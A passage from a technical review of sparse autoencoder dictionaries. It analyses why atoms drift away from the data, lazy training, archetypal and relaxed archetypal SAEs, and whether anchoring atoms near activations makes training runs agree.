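$$D = (Z^{\top}Z)^{-1}Z^{\top}X$$

If no two atoms ever fire together, $Z^{\top}Z$ is diagonal, so every activation has a nonnegative weight in every atom and all the atoms lie in the conic hull. K-means is the extreme case. If two atoms fire together on even one activation, at least one weight in the solution is negative, because a nonnegative matrix has a nonnegative inverse only if each row has a single nonzero entry. An atom with a negative weight might still lie in the hull, since it may be possible to write it another way with nonnegative weights, but this isn't guaranteed.

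### Two data points and three dictionaries

Let the data be (1, 0) and (1, 1), and let one atom be (1, 0). The conic hull is the wedge between 0 and 45 degrees. Here are three choices for the second atom:

| Second atom | Angle from the first | Code for (1, 1) | Sum of the code | OOD score of the second atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1)/√2 | 135° | 2 and 1.41 | 3.41 | 1.00 |
| (0, 1) | 90° | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.29 |
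| (1, 1)/√2 | 45° | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

All three dictionaries reconstruct both points perfectly with a linear encoder and at most two active atoms. In each one, the first atom alone reconstructs the point (1, 0), with weight 1.

In the first row, the first atom contributes (2, 0), twice as much as needed, and the second contributes (−1, 1), which removes the excess. The data-anchored term for the second atom is (1.41, 1.41), which points toward the activation (1, 1). The out-of-data term is also (1.41, 1.41), so the two terms cancel and the atom stays at right angles to its nearest activation.

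The second atom could equally be at any other angle $\theta$ from 45 degrees up to, but not including, 180. It then needs a weight of $1/\sin\theta$, the first atom needs $1 - \cot\theta$, and the sum of the code is

$$1 + \tan(\theta/2)$$

A TopK SAE with $k = 2$ has zero loss for every angle in this range, so the final angle depends on where training starts. Two runs could end with second atoms more than 90 degrees apart. In this example, the freedom to leave the data makes runs learn different atoms, as Fel and colleagues suppose. An L1 penalty would remove the ambiguity, because the sum of the code is smallest at 45 degrees, where the atom matches a data point. Setting $k = 1$ would also remove it.

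However, the atom nearest the data may not be the correct one. If the network produced (1, 1) by adding a feature (0, 1) to a feature (1, 0), then the correct second atom is (0, 1), which lies outside the hull and incurs a larger L1 penalty. Dorrell shows that, in general, a feature that is active only when another one is can't be part of an L1 optimum unless the two have the same direction. For example, if a "labrador" feature fires only alongside a "dog" feature, the optimum replaces the pair with one atom for labradors and another for all other dogs. Researchers call this feature absorption.

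A constant offset changes which atoms minimise the L1 penalty. Suppose the SAE adds (1, 0) to every reconstruction. The single atom (0, 1) then describes both points with code sums of 0 and 1, for a total of 1, compared with 2.41 for the best dictionary without an offset. In general, an L1 penalty favours atoms along the rays from the offset to the activations. Dorrell finds that for a very small penalty the best offset is the geometric median, the point whose total distance from all the activations is smallest. Because the OOD score measures angles from the origin, an atom that points from the offset exactly at an activation can score poorly if the offset is far from the origin.

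With enough atoms, an L1 optimum needs only atoms that point along activations. If an activation uses two atoms, a single atom aligned with it can give the same reconstruction with a smaller code sum, because one side of a triangle is shorter than the other two together. In the limit, each ray of data gets its own atom, and the dictionary is a list of memorised activations. Dorrell proves that with enough atoms every local minimum is also global, but the proof needs $N(N+1)/2$ atoms for $N$ activations, which is about $3 \times 10^{16}$ for the 250 million activations that DINOv2 produces on ImageNet. A real dictionary has to share each atom among many activations, so the result indicates which way an L1 penalty pushes the atoms but not where they end up.

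### Cancellation in trained SAEs

The two-point example makes TopK look worse than it is. With two atoms and $k = 2$, the limit on active atoms has no effect. With $k = 32$ and thousands of atoms, using two atoms where one would do takes up a place that another atom could have filled to reduce the error. Training a TopK SAE therefore discourages cancellation somewhat, but only through this limit, because the loss does not penalize the size of the code entries.

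Fel and colleagues measured cancellation directly. Their negative interference is

$$\big\|\text{ReLU}\big(-(Z^{\top}Z) \odot (DD^{\top})\big)\big\|_2$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. The measure is positive when two atoms fire together and point more than 90 degrees apart. In the two-point example, only the first dictionary has any. On DINOv2, they found 40 for an L1 SAE, 136 for a TopK SAE, and 243 for a JumpReLU SAE, which zeroes every code entry below a learned threshold. The relaxed archetypal SAE had 0.012. Cancellation is therefore common in ordinary SAEs and less so with an L1 penalty, as the example suggests. The L1 SAE also had a lower OOD score than the TopK SAE (0.45 against 0.55) and better stability (0.71 against 0.54).

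This is only weak support for the mechanism, because an L1 penalty also shrinks the codes, and smaller codes reduce negative interference even if the atoms don't change. The same comparison also includes evidence against the mechanism. Semi-NMF, a relative of nonnegative matrix factorisation that requires nonnegative codes but lets atoms point in any direction, had negative interference of only 0.005, yet its atoms were about as far from the data as those of the L1 SAE. Unless its codes are on a very different scale, its atoms ended up that far from the data with almost no cancellation. A correct atom can also have a poor OOD score without any cancellation.

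### Dead and rare atoms

An atom can also be far from the data because it started there and never moved. Dead atoms are the clearest case, since they receive no gradient. Solving for the best decoder exactly doesn't necessarily help. Budd and colleagues propose a training method that alternates between gradient steps for the encoder and an exact solution for the decoder, with a small cost for moving the decoder from its previous value. It follows from their formula that an atom with no nonzero codes keeps its old direction. (Some other methods re-seed dead atoms from the data.)

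Fel and colleagues report a dead-atom rate of 0.00 for all three ordinary SAEs, so dead atoms can't explain most of the distance they measured.

Rare atoms seldom receive gradients. Under plain gradient descent, the part of an atom outside the span decays at a rate proportional to how often the atom fires times its mean squared strength when it fires. An atom that fires once per million activations therefore needs about a thousand times as many steps to decay by the same amount as an equally strong one that fires once per thousand. Inside the span, the random part of an atom decays at the same rate as the atom approaches the regression solution. Adam partly compensates by taking relatively larger steps for parameters with small gradients. Still, slow movement could help explain why Song and colleagues found such poor agreement between runs among their rarest atoms.

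A synthetic experiment separates rarity from other difficulties fairly well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them. They trained SAEs with 3,200 atoms and a target of 20 active atoms, so both settings matched how the data was built. They counted a feature as recovered if some atom had a cosine similarity of at least about 0.8 with it.

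When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When Korznikov and colleagues varied the frequencies from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred, the TopK SAE recovered only 43%, almost all of them among the most frequent. The number of features, the dimension and the average number of active features (about 20) stayed the same, so the uneven frequencies are the likely cause.

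The three other designs they tested did much worse: JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which keeps the largest code entries across a whole batch instead of for each activation) and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of different sizes). These designs recovered almost none of the features when all were equally common. When frequencies varied, they recovered 7% to 9% of the features but still explained about 71% of the variance, as the TopK SAE did.

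An SAE can reconstruct its inputs well even if most of its atoms don't match a feature. But we can't tell from a low recovery rate whether the unmatched atoms stayed near their random initial values or moved somewhere else. A rare feature also contributes little to the total error, so even an SAE trained to its optimum might leave it out.

### Lazy training

Korznikov and colleagues propose that even atoms that fire often normally stay close to their random initial values. They call this lazy training, a term from the theory of neural networks. Under this hypothesis, an SAE reduces its error through many small adjustments to its atoms.

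The direct evidence comes from the early training of one JumpReLU SAE. After 5% of the training steps, it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its atoms had barely turned. After 10%, it explained 82%, and the atoms were still close to their initial directions. The paper is inconsistent about how close, giving the cosine similarities as near 1.0 in one place and near 0.8 in another. These measurements don't cover the last 90% of training, when atoms could have turned much further while the error fell slowly.

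To test the hypothesis, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose atoms couldn't move far. They trained SAEs with 73,728 atoms on two layers of the language model Gemma-2-2B, and one with 131,072 atoms on a layer of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens of web text for each. In the frozen-decoder version, the atoms keep their random starting directions. In the soft-frozen version, an atom can turn up to 37 degrees from its starting direction (a cosine similarity of 0.8), and they project it back if a training step takes it further. A third version freezes the encoder instead and trains the decoder.

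They drew random starts in two ways. Isotropic starts are equally likely to point in any direction. Covariance-matched starts come from a normal distribution with the same covariance as 100,000 real activations, so they favour the directions in which the data vary most.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active atoms on average:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
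|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.8 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.9 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen decoder, isotropic | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder, isotropic | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

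Probing measures how well a single code entry predicts a concept such as sentiment or the language of a text, and guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing replaces some of the code entries for one subject with those for another. A good edit would change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its answer for the language Parisians speak as French. Korznikov and colleagues also used one language model to describe what activates each atom, and another to predict from that description which passages would activate it. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on this test and the fully trained one 0.90.

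The claim that the restricted SAEs "match" fully trained ones is overstated. Across all layers and designs, with three seeds each, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing, and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

Some of the near-ties also mean little. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder JumpReLU SAE failed: it explained none of the variance, and its probing performance was at chance. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves the others alone, so an edit that does nothing can score about 0.5. Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B gives a better test, because the scores there vary much more.

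Probing and the description test use only the codes, which the encoder computes. An SAE with a frozen decoder can therefore do well on both by learning when to fire, even if its atoms point in random directions. Explained variance and causal editing also depend on the atoms, and scores on both fall sharply when the atoms are frozen. The covariance-matched start recovers some of the lost explained variance, adding 0.14 to 0.16 for frozen-decoder BatchTopK SAEs on all three layers. So atoms that follow the overall spread of the data help even if they are never trained, but the fully trained SAE still scores much higher.

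### How much 37 degrees allows

The soft-frozen SAE does nearly as well as the fully trained one on most of these tests, and Korznikov and colleagues take this as strong support for lazy training. They calculate that the chance that any of the 73,728 atoms can reach an arbitrary feature direction is below $10^{-315}$, and conclude that the atoms can't be learning meaningful directions.

The calculation is right about exact alignment, but an atom can still get close to a feature. If an atom starts at right angles to a feature and turns 37 degrees towards it, their cosine similarity is 0.6. The closest of 73,728 random starts in 2,304 dimensions already has a similarity of about 0.1 with the feature, so the same turn can bring it to 0.68. That is more than thirty standard deviations above chance and just below the usual 0.7 threshold for a match.

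For the same reason, an atom can stay near its random start and still be close to the data. If 500 million activations were spread evenly in 2,304 dimensions, a random direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with its nearest activation. Turning it 37 degrees towards that activation would raise the similarity to 0.70, which is an OOD score of 0.30. Fel and colleagues measured higher scores in ordinary SAEs, whose atoms were free to move anywhere, though they used a different model.

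Even smaller turns can matter when many atoms fire together. Suppose that 160 atoms fire with equal strength to reconstruct an activation, and each has turned 18 degrees towards it from a random start. Each atom contributes 0.31 along the activation, for a total of about 50. The random parts mostly cancel, and their sum has a length of about 12, so the full sum has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the activation. A real atom helps reconstruct many activations and can't turn towards all of them, but this effect may be part of why explained variance rises from 0.43 to 0.69 when atoms can turn by 18 degrees.

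Agreement between runs is better evidence about how far atoms move over a whole training run. Suppose that two runs start an atom in perpendicular directions $s_1$ and $s_2$, and that both turn it 37 degrees towards the same feature $f$, which is perpendicular to both starts. The atoms end at

$$0.8\,s_1 + 0.6\,f \quad \text{and} \quad 0.8\,s_2 + 0.6\,f$$

Their cosine similarity is 0.36, so they don't count as a match even though both runs found the same feature. To be much more similar, each atom would have to turn towards the other run's random start, and nothing in training would make it do so. Random starts are nearly perpendicular. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B, a random start typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.08 with even the closest of 131,072 starts in another run.

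Yet 30% of the atoms matched between Paulo and Belrose's two runs on this model. Those atoms almost certainly turned much further than 37 degrees in at least one run. Lazy training could still describe many of the other 70%. If it does, those atoms differ between runs because their starting directions differed, and their distance from the data need not play a part. One could test this by measuring how far each atom turned from its start, and comparing the atoms that reappear in another run with those that don't.

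## Constraints and starting points that keep atoms near the data

Constraining every atom to be a mixture of activations prevents training from leaving it at a random starting direction. Fel and colleagues built archetypal SAEs on this idea, which comes from a statistical method about thirty years older. Less strict methods only choose where an atom starts or penalize it for moving away from the data, and training determines its final direction.

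### Older methods that build atoms from data

Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman introduced archetypal analysis in 1994. It describes each data point as a mixture of a few pure types, called archetypes, and each archetype as a mixture of data points. In the formulation of *Deep Archetypal Analysis* (2019), with the letters changed, the method looks for

$$X \approx ZD, \qquad D = WX$$

where the rows of both $Z$ and $W$ are nonnegative and sum to one. The two constraints work against each other. Each data point has to be close to an average of archetypes, which pushes the archetypes outwards until their hull covers the data. Each archetype has to be an average of data points, which stops it at the edge. For three activations at (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1), the best three archetypes are the activations themselves.

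Convex nonnegative matrix factorisation (convex NMF) builds its atoms the same way but lets code entries take any nonnegative value. The atoms then don't have to surround the data, because a large code entry can scale up an atom as far as needed.

Separable factorisation picks its atoms directly from the data. It assumes that each atom appears alone in at least one data point, as when one pixel of a satellite image shows only water. The successive projections algorithm takes the longest data point as its first atom, removes that direction from all the points, picks the point with the longest remainder, and repeats. Each round removes one dimension, so the algorithm finds at most $d$ atoms, which is too few for superposition. It also reconstructs the data poorly when no data point contains just one atom, as *Non-negative Matrix Factorization via Archetypal Analysis* (2017) illustrates.

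*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) uses language model activations as atoms, without this limit on their number. It computes codes by matching pursuit, which finds the atom with the largest absolute inner product with the activation, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. Its atoms have an OOD score of 0 by construction. But unlike an SAE's nonnegative code, an ITDA code can have negative weights, so it can subtract one activation from another to isolate how they differ.

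Building atoms from data doesn't make the solution unique. *A geometric approach to archetypal analysis and non-negative matrix factorization* (2014) notes that archetypal analysis is a nonconvex problem and that its algorithm converges to a local minimum. Different starting points can therefore produce different archetypes.

### Building an archetypal SAE

An archetypal SAE (A-SAE) combines the equation $D = WX$ with the encoder of an ordinary SAE. Its codes are nonnegative and sparse but don't have to sum to one, so it is closer to convex NMF than to archetypal analysis. A TopK loss doesn't push its atoms to the edge of the data, and they need not be pure types in Cutler and Breiman's sense.

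$W$ has one weight for every pair of atom and activation. For 2,000 atoms and the 250 million DINOv2 activations from ImageNet, that is 500 billion weights. Fel and colleagues therefore replace $X$ with a much smaller matrix $C$, whose rows are 32,000 k-means centroids in their main experiments. The algorithm then has four steps:

1. Run k-means on the activations and fix the centroids $C$ for the rest of training.
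2. Set $W$ to the identity, with zeros in the extra columns, so that atom 1 starts at centroid 1, atom 2 at centroid 2, and so on.
3. Compute $D = WC$, reconstruct a batch of activations, and update the encoder and $W$ by gradient descent.
4. Set negative entries of $W$ to zero, divide each row by its sum, and return to step 3.

With 2,000 atoms, $W$ has 64 million weights, compared with 1.5 million for a free dictionary in 768 dimensions. The extra weights don't add flexibility, because many different rows of $W$ give the same atom. Any point in the hull of the centroids can be written as a weighted average of at most 769 of them. *Near-Convex Archetypal Analysis* (2019) emphasises that the weights in archetypal methods show how each archetype is built from the data. That advantage is weaker here, because each row of $W$ is only one of many ways to build the same atom.

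The fourth step clips and rescales each row, which is cruder than moving it to the nearest valid row. Suppose an update leaves a row with weights 1.2, 0.3 and −0.1. Clipping and rescaling gives 0.8, 0.2 and 0, whereas the nearest valid row is 0.95, 0.05 and 0. Moving to the nearest valid row tends to set small weights to zero, but rescaling never sets a positive weight to zero. These small weights can add up. If an update adds 0.0001 to half of a row's 32,000 weights, the additions total 1.6, and rescaling cuts the weight of the starting centroid from 1 to 0.38. Fel and colleagues rely on $W$ being sparse to keep atoms close to individual data points, but their loss doesn't reward sparsity in $W$.

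They also tried four other ways of choosing $C$, using an A-SAE on DINOv2:

- The local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are.
- An isolation forest, which splits the data at random and looks for points that end up alone after few splits.
- A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the dense part of the data.
- The corners of the data's convex hull after projection onto the first ten principal components.

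K-means did best. Most of the alternatives find unusual points or the edge of the data, whereas k-means averages them out. This is slightly awkward because Fel and colleagues recommend the edge on theoretical grounds.

### What the hull rules out

By Proposition E.1, the atoms of an A-SAE lie in the convex hull of the data, and the reconstructions lie in the data's conic hull. Replacing the data with $C$ loses no expressive power if $C$ contains all the extreme points (corners) of the convex hull.

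Centroids generally don't meet this condition, because an average of several different points is never a corner. In the triangle example, suppose k-means puts (3, 1) and (1, 1) in one cluster and (1, 3) in another. The centroids are (2, 1) and (1, 3). Their conic hull begins at 27 degrees, while the hull of the original points begins at 18 degrees, the direction of (3, 1). As a result, the best reconstruction of (3, 1) is off by 0.45.

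Adding the corners to $C$ isn't practical, because in high dimensions almost every point can be one. For example, among 250 million activations with 768 independent, standardised, normally distributed entries, each activation has an inner product of about 768 with itself but only about 170 with the most similar of the others. No average of the others can have a larger inner product with it than that, so each activation is a corner. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so they should have fewer corners, but Fel and colleagues concede that finding them all is still intractable.

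The condition is sufficient, but it isn't necessary on centred data, where the convex hull limits an atom's length but not its direction. The hull of k-means centroids that span the space also limits only length, because the centroids sum to zero when weighted by cluster size.

This implies more than Fel and colleagues conclude. In any TopK SAE trained on centred data, we can shrink all the atoms by the same factor until they fit inside the hull, and scale up the encoder's outputs by that factor. The same $k$ entries are still the largest, the reconstructions don't change, and the atoms now satisfy the archetypal constraint exactly. If the activations were standardised, as Fel and colleagues write, the A-SAE can therefore represent every dictionary that an ordinary TopK SAE can, up to length, and the archetypal construction can only affect which of these dictionaries training finds.

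The constraint may well affect which directions atoms take, since only short atoms can point far from the centroids. With 32,000 evenly spread centroids of equal length in 768 dimensions, an atom in a typical direction can be at most about 16% as long as a centroid. The encoder has to compensate with large code entries.

The gradient changes too. If $G$ is the gradient for a free dictionary, then a plain gradient step on $W$, before clipping and rescaling, moves the dictionary by

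$$\Delta D = -\eta\, G\, C^{\top}C$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The factor $C^{\top}C$ speeds up movement along directions in which the centroids vary a lot and slows it along the others. An atom that needs to turn towards a low-variance direction will get there slowly.

This could explain why Brzozowski and Chung measured worse reconstruction with the constraint. On Pythia-160m, their archetypal SAE explained 76% of the variance, while an unconstrained TopK SAE that started from centroids explained 91%. On DINOv2 activations for rabbit images, the figures were 54% and 57%. Slow or poorly conditioned training seems a more likely cause than the smaller set of allowed dictionaries that Brzozowski and Chung blame, because they centred their activations, so the constraint should have excluded hardly any directions. Fel and colleagues' much larger run on DINOv2 showed almost no gap, with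 89.3% for a relaxed archetypal SAE and 89.5% for an ordinary TopK SAE.

### The relaxed version and the size of delta

Since they couldn't list the extreme points, Fel and colleagues let atoms leave the hull slightly. The relaxed archetypal SAE (RA-SAE) uses

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

where $\Lambda$ is a learned matrix with one row per atom. It starts at zero, and a parameter $\delta$ limits its size. With this addition, reconstruction on DINOv2 reached the level of an unconstrained TopK SAE. The RA-SAE's OOD score there was 0.060, compared with 0.087 for convex NMF and 0.551 for the TopK SAE, so its atoms really did end up near activations.

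Fel and colleagues state the limit differently in their text and their code. In the text, they require $\|\Lambda\|_2^2 \leq \delta$, which bounds the squared norm of the whole matrix. In the code, they shrink any row of $\Lambda$ whose norm exceeds $\delta$. For $\delta = 0.01$, the code lets each atom move by up to 0.01. The formula in the text would allow up to 0.1 if applied to each row separately, and less than that on average if all the atoms had to share the limit.

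Either way, $\delta$ is a length, so its effect depends on the length of the vector it modifies. If $WC$ gives an atom of length $r$, then $\Lambda$ can turn it by at most $\arcsin(\delta/r)$:

| Length of the atom before relaxation | $\delta = 0.01$ | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.7 (a typical standardised activation in 768 dimensions) | 0.02° | 0.2° | 2° |
| 5 | 0.1° | 1.1° | 12° |
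| 1 | 0.6° | 6° | 90° |

If the atom is shorter than $\delta$, it can point in any direction. Centroids are typically shorter than activations because averaging cancels some of the differences between activations, and averages of centroids are shorter still. An atom that mixes many centroids of centred data may be so short that $\Lambda$ mostly determines its direction. The same $\delta$ can therefore have a negligible effect on one atom and remove the constraint on another.

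No single value of $\delta$ was best in all of Fel and colleagues' tests. One of their benchmarks measures how closely atoms match the directions that an image classifier uses. On that benchmark, for the vision model ConvNeXt, $\delta = 1$ gave the worst score with 512 atoms, below the ordinary SAE, and the best with 32,000 atoms.

Brzozowski and Chung argue that $\delta$ also limits the distance between two runs that share their centroids, to at most $2\delta$. This is true only if both runs also end with the same $W$, since $W$ can move atoms too. The bound is also trivial in their experiments, because they set $\delta = 1$ and measured cosine distance, which cannot exceed 2.

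### Two more propositions

Fel and colleagues offer Proposition E.2 as a stability guarantee. Take two datasets $X$ and $X'$ that differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), and an archetypal dictionary with $m$ atoms built from each. Then

$$\|D - D'\|_F \leq \sqrt{m}\,\varepsilon + 2\sqrt{m}\,\min(\|X\|_F, \|X'\|_F)$$

The first term vanishes when the datasets are identical, but the second remains. The second term also grows with the size of the dataset, so the guarantee weakens with more data.

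For activations of length one, a simple argument gives a much tighter bound than Proposition E.2. An average of unit vectors has length at most one, so two such averages differ by at most 2, and two dictionaries of $m$ atoms differ by at most $2\sqrt{m}$ in Frobenius norm. With 2,000 atoms, this is 89. A matrix of $n$ unit vectors has Frobenius norm $\sqrt{n}$, so for identical datasets Proposition E.2 gives $2\sqrt{mn}$, or about 1.4 million for 250 million activations. The simple bound also holds for ordinary SAEs with atoms of length one, so Fel and colleagues are wrong that the unconstrained case has no comparably simple bound.

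The proposition is weak because it allows any $W$ and $W'$. A useful guarantee would have to show that training on similar data leads to similar weights, but this one doesn't involve training. Its first term shows that if two runs end with the same $W$, small changes in the data cause small changes in the atoms. Whether runs do end with similar weights has to be tested empirically.

By Proposition E.3, the rank of an archetypal dictionary can't exceed the rank of the data. But any dictionary in $d$ dimensions has rank at most $d$, and activations usually have full rank or close to it. The bound matters only when the data occupy a smaller subspace, and even an unconstrained dictionary ends up in that subspace if training reaches the optimum. The bound also can't explain the low *stable* rank of the archetypal dictionaries, which depends on how unevenly the atoms spread, not on how many dimensions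 they occupy.

Of the four propositions, only E.4, which bounds the OOD score, limits how far an atom can be from individual activations, and it does so only if one activation dominates the average.

### Data-based starting points

The simplest alternative is to start each atom at a centroid and then train it freely. This takes one line of code and adds no parameters. In Brzozowski and Chung's experiments, it reduced reconstruction quality only slightly. The free SAE explained 57.0% of the variance on DINOv2 and 91.4% on Pythia-160m with a centroid start, compared with 57.3% and 93.7% with random starts. Training can still move the atoms away from the centroids, but they start near the data instead of in a random direction, and an atom that never moves stays at its centroid.

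A starting point can come from the data without being close to any activation. *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs* (2026) starts each atom at a concept vector, which is the mean activation over examples of a concept minus the mean over counterexamples. Because the counterexamples have negative weights, this vector can lie outside both hulls of uncentred data. That can help, because subtracting the mean for other dogs from the mean for labradors can isolate what is specific to labradors.

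*VASAE* (2026) anchors SAE directions to a language model's vocabulary embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. The residual stream starts as the token's embedding, so these anchors are activations at the start of the network. Each layer then adds its output, so by the middle of the model the embeddings may be far from the activations. *VASAE* suggests that for later layers, the directions the model uses to predict the next token may be better anchors. Both kinds of anchor are meant to give atoms names, and any closeness to the data would be a side effect.

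Re-seeding applies the same idea during training. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described a widely used version in 2023. At intervals, they picked training inputs with a probability that rose with the SAE's error on them, and set the direction of each dead atom to match one of these inputs. A re-seeded atom starts with an OOD score of 0 because it copies an activation. But a badly reconstructed activation is probably a mixture of several features, and which activation an atom copies depends on chance. So re-seeding could bring atoms closer to the data but add another source of difference between runs.

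*GeoSAE* (2026), which trains SAEs on a model of brain scans, argues against combining re-seeding with its own penalty, because re-seeded features start "far from the manifold-consistent landscape" and destabilise training. The penalty encourages neighbouring activations to get similar encoder outputs before the TopK step discards most of them. It doesn't measure an atom's distance from the data, so an atom can copy an activation exactly and still have an encoder direction that violates the penalty. The penalty gives every encoder direction a gradient, including those of dead atoms, but it doesn't involve the decoder, so it can't move a dead atom itself.

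### Penalties on distance

A penalty is a compromise between a hard constraint and a free dictionary. For NMF, *Non-negative Matrix Factorization via Archetypal Analysis* adds up two distances, one from the data to the hull of the atoms and one from the atoms to the hull of the data:

$$\sum_i \text{dist}\big(x_i, \text{conv}(D)\big) + \lambda \sum_j \text{dist}\big(D_j, \text{conv}(X)\big)$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is NMF, apart from any sign constraint on the atoms, and a very large $\lambda$ gives archetypal analysis. For values of $\lambda$ in between, the atoms may leave the hull if that improves the reconstruction enough. In one of the paper's examples, this gives a better estimate of the true archetypes than atoms picked from the data.

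The same penalty would do little for an SAE trained on centred data, because shrinking the atoms would reduce it. Penalising the OOD score itself would prevent this, since cosine similarity ignores length. But it would require searching for the nearest activation to every atom throughout training, and it would also move correct atoms away from their features when those features never dominate an activation.

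One could instead penalise the distance between an atom and the activations that use it. Local coordinate coding, which *Fast and Robust Archetypal Analysis for Representation Learning* (2014) describes as a relative of archetypal analysis, works along these lines, and *K-Deep Simplex* (2020) uses learned points to approximate the data locally. A simple version of the cost is

$$\sum_i z_i \|x - D_i\|^2$$

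This penalty is reasonable for data on a curved surface, where nearby points are good building blocks, but it suits superposition poorly. If an activation is the sum of 20 perpendicular features of length one, each correct atom is at a distance of $\sqrt{19}$, or about 4.4, from the activation, while an atom that copies the whole activation is at distance 0, so the penalty would favour the copy.

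### Later uses of archetypal SAEs

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a much larger archetypal SAE to study DINOv2. It has 32,000 atoms built from 128,000 centroids, uses an average of eight atoms per token, and explained more than 88% of the variance. A full matrix with one weight per atom and centroid has 4.1 billion entries, compared with 25 million for a free dictionary. The abstract describes the dictionary as "initialized at random", which doesn't match the identity initialization in the original code. This difference matters for any claim about why such dictionaries are stable.

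The paper's dictionary contains pairs of atoms pointing in nearly opposite directions. If two atoms in a convex hull point in exactly opposite directions, the hull contains the origin, because the origin lies on the line between them. The nearly opposite pairs therefore suggest that the activations were centred, or close to it, in which case the constraint excluded few or no directions.

The other is a hypothesis about DINOv2 that *Into the Rabbit Hull* reached with an archetypal SAE. It proposes that an activation is a sum of several mixtures, for example one of animals, one of colours and one of textures. If so, the archetype "rabbit" never occurs without some colour and texture, and it will often lie outside the convex hull of the activations. This gives a reason to doubt that such archetypes are averages of activations.

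Brzozowski and Chung tested RA-SAEs on a language model by training one with 4,096 atoms on Pythia-160m. They used 4,096 centroids from 500,000 tokens, so each centroid averages only about 120 activations, compared with about 7,800 in Fel and colleagues' DINOv2 experiments.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, argue that the hull constraint makes an SAE more likely to merge related concepts. In their model, a family has $K$ children, such as apple, banana and pear, whose directions are $v + \alpha r_i$. The parent direction $v$ ("fruit") is common to all of them, and the $r_i$ are perpendicular to it and to each other. When $k$ children are active, coding each one costs $\lambda k$, where $\lambda$ is the price of an active atom. Using only the parent atom costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is cheaper when

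$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For an archetypal SAE, they multiply this threshold by $1 - k/K$, where $k$ of the $K$ children are active. With two of eight children active, the threshold falls from $2\alpha^2$ to $1.5\alpha^2$, so a smaller sparsity penalty is enough to make the children merge into the parent.

They present this argument as a heuristic. It assumes that a pure child can't be an average of data points, which is false in their own model. Each child is active independently, so sometimes only one is active, and the activation is then exactly that child. With eight children, a 30% chance of each being active, and their 20,000 samples, any given child appears alone in about 500 samples. The argument is better suited to concepts that never occur alone, or to centroids that blend several children.

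Zhang and colleagues also report that an archetypal SAE "collapses" on Pythia activations, with the same atom responding most strongly to every word in a family. They give few training details. If the activations weren't centred, a single atom along the mean activation could produce this result regardless of the hull constraint.

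## Does keeping atoms near the data make runs agree?

Most of the evidence that anchoring makes runs agree comes from one set of experiments on vision models by Fel and colleagues, published at ICML in 2025. In June 2026, Brzozowski and Chung repeated a small part of them with different starting points and attributed the agreement to the shared starting dictionary. Their results show that runs can agree without the hull constraint, but closeness to the data may still matter, because the shared dictionary in their tests consisted of averages of the data.

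### Six methods on DINOv2

Fel and colleagues ran five image models (DINOv2, SigLIP, ViT, ConvNeXt and ResNet50) on all of ImageNet, which gave about 60 million activations for ConvNeXt and 250 million for DINOv2. They trained on these activations for 50 passes. To measure stability, they trained each method four times with different seeds, on four models at five levels of sparsity. They report that archetypal SAEs had a better trade-off between stability and reconstruction than the existing methods.

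Their most detailed figures are for DINOv2, with 2,000 atoms and 90% of the code entries at zero, so about 200 atoms fire on each activation. The rows below run from the worst reconstruction to the best, with the relaxed archetypal SAE (RA-SAE) last. Coherence is the similarity of the two most similar atoms in a dictionary.

| Method | Explained variance (R²) | Stability | OOD score | Stable rank | Coherence |
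|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.087 | 6.65 | 0.999 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.430 | 5.38 | 0.999 |
| L1 SAE | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.451 | 86.8 | 0.838 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.551 | 141.6 | 0.728 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.539 | 0.551 | 128.0 | 0.560 |
| RA-SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.060 | 5.89 | 0.973 |

The RA-SAE is a TopK SAE with an archetypal dictionary. This change lowers explained variance by only 0.2 percentage points, while raising stability from 0.542 to 0.927 and lowering the OOD score from 0.551 to 0.060. If every matched pair of atoms had the average similarity, the angle between the two atoms would shrink from 57 degrees to 22. This is a large improvement for someone who just wants two runs to produce the same dictionary.

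Among the five methods other than the RA-SAE, better reconstruction always comes with lower stability. The RA-SAE breaks this pattern, so the case for anchoring depends on what separates it from the TopK SAE. Unfortunately, the two differ in several ways. The RA-SAE's atoms have to stay near a hull, training adjusts mixing weights as well as the atoms, the atoms start at centroids, and (if Brzozowski and Chung are right) they start at the *same* centroids in every run.

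### Stable atoms far from the data

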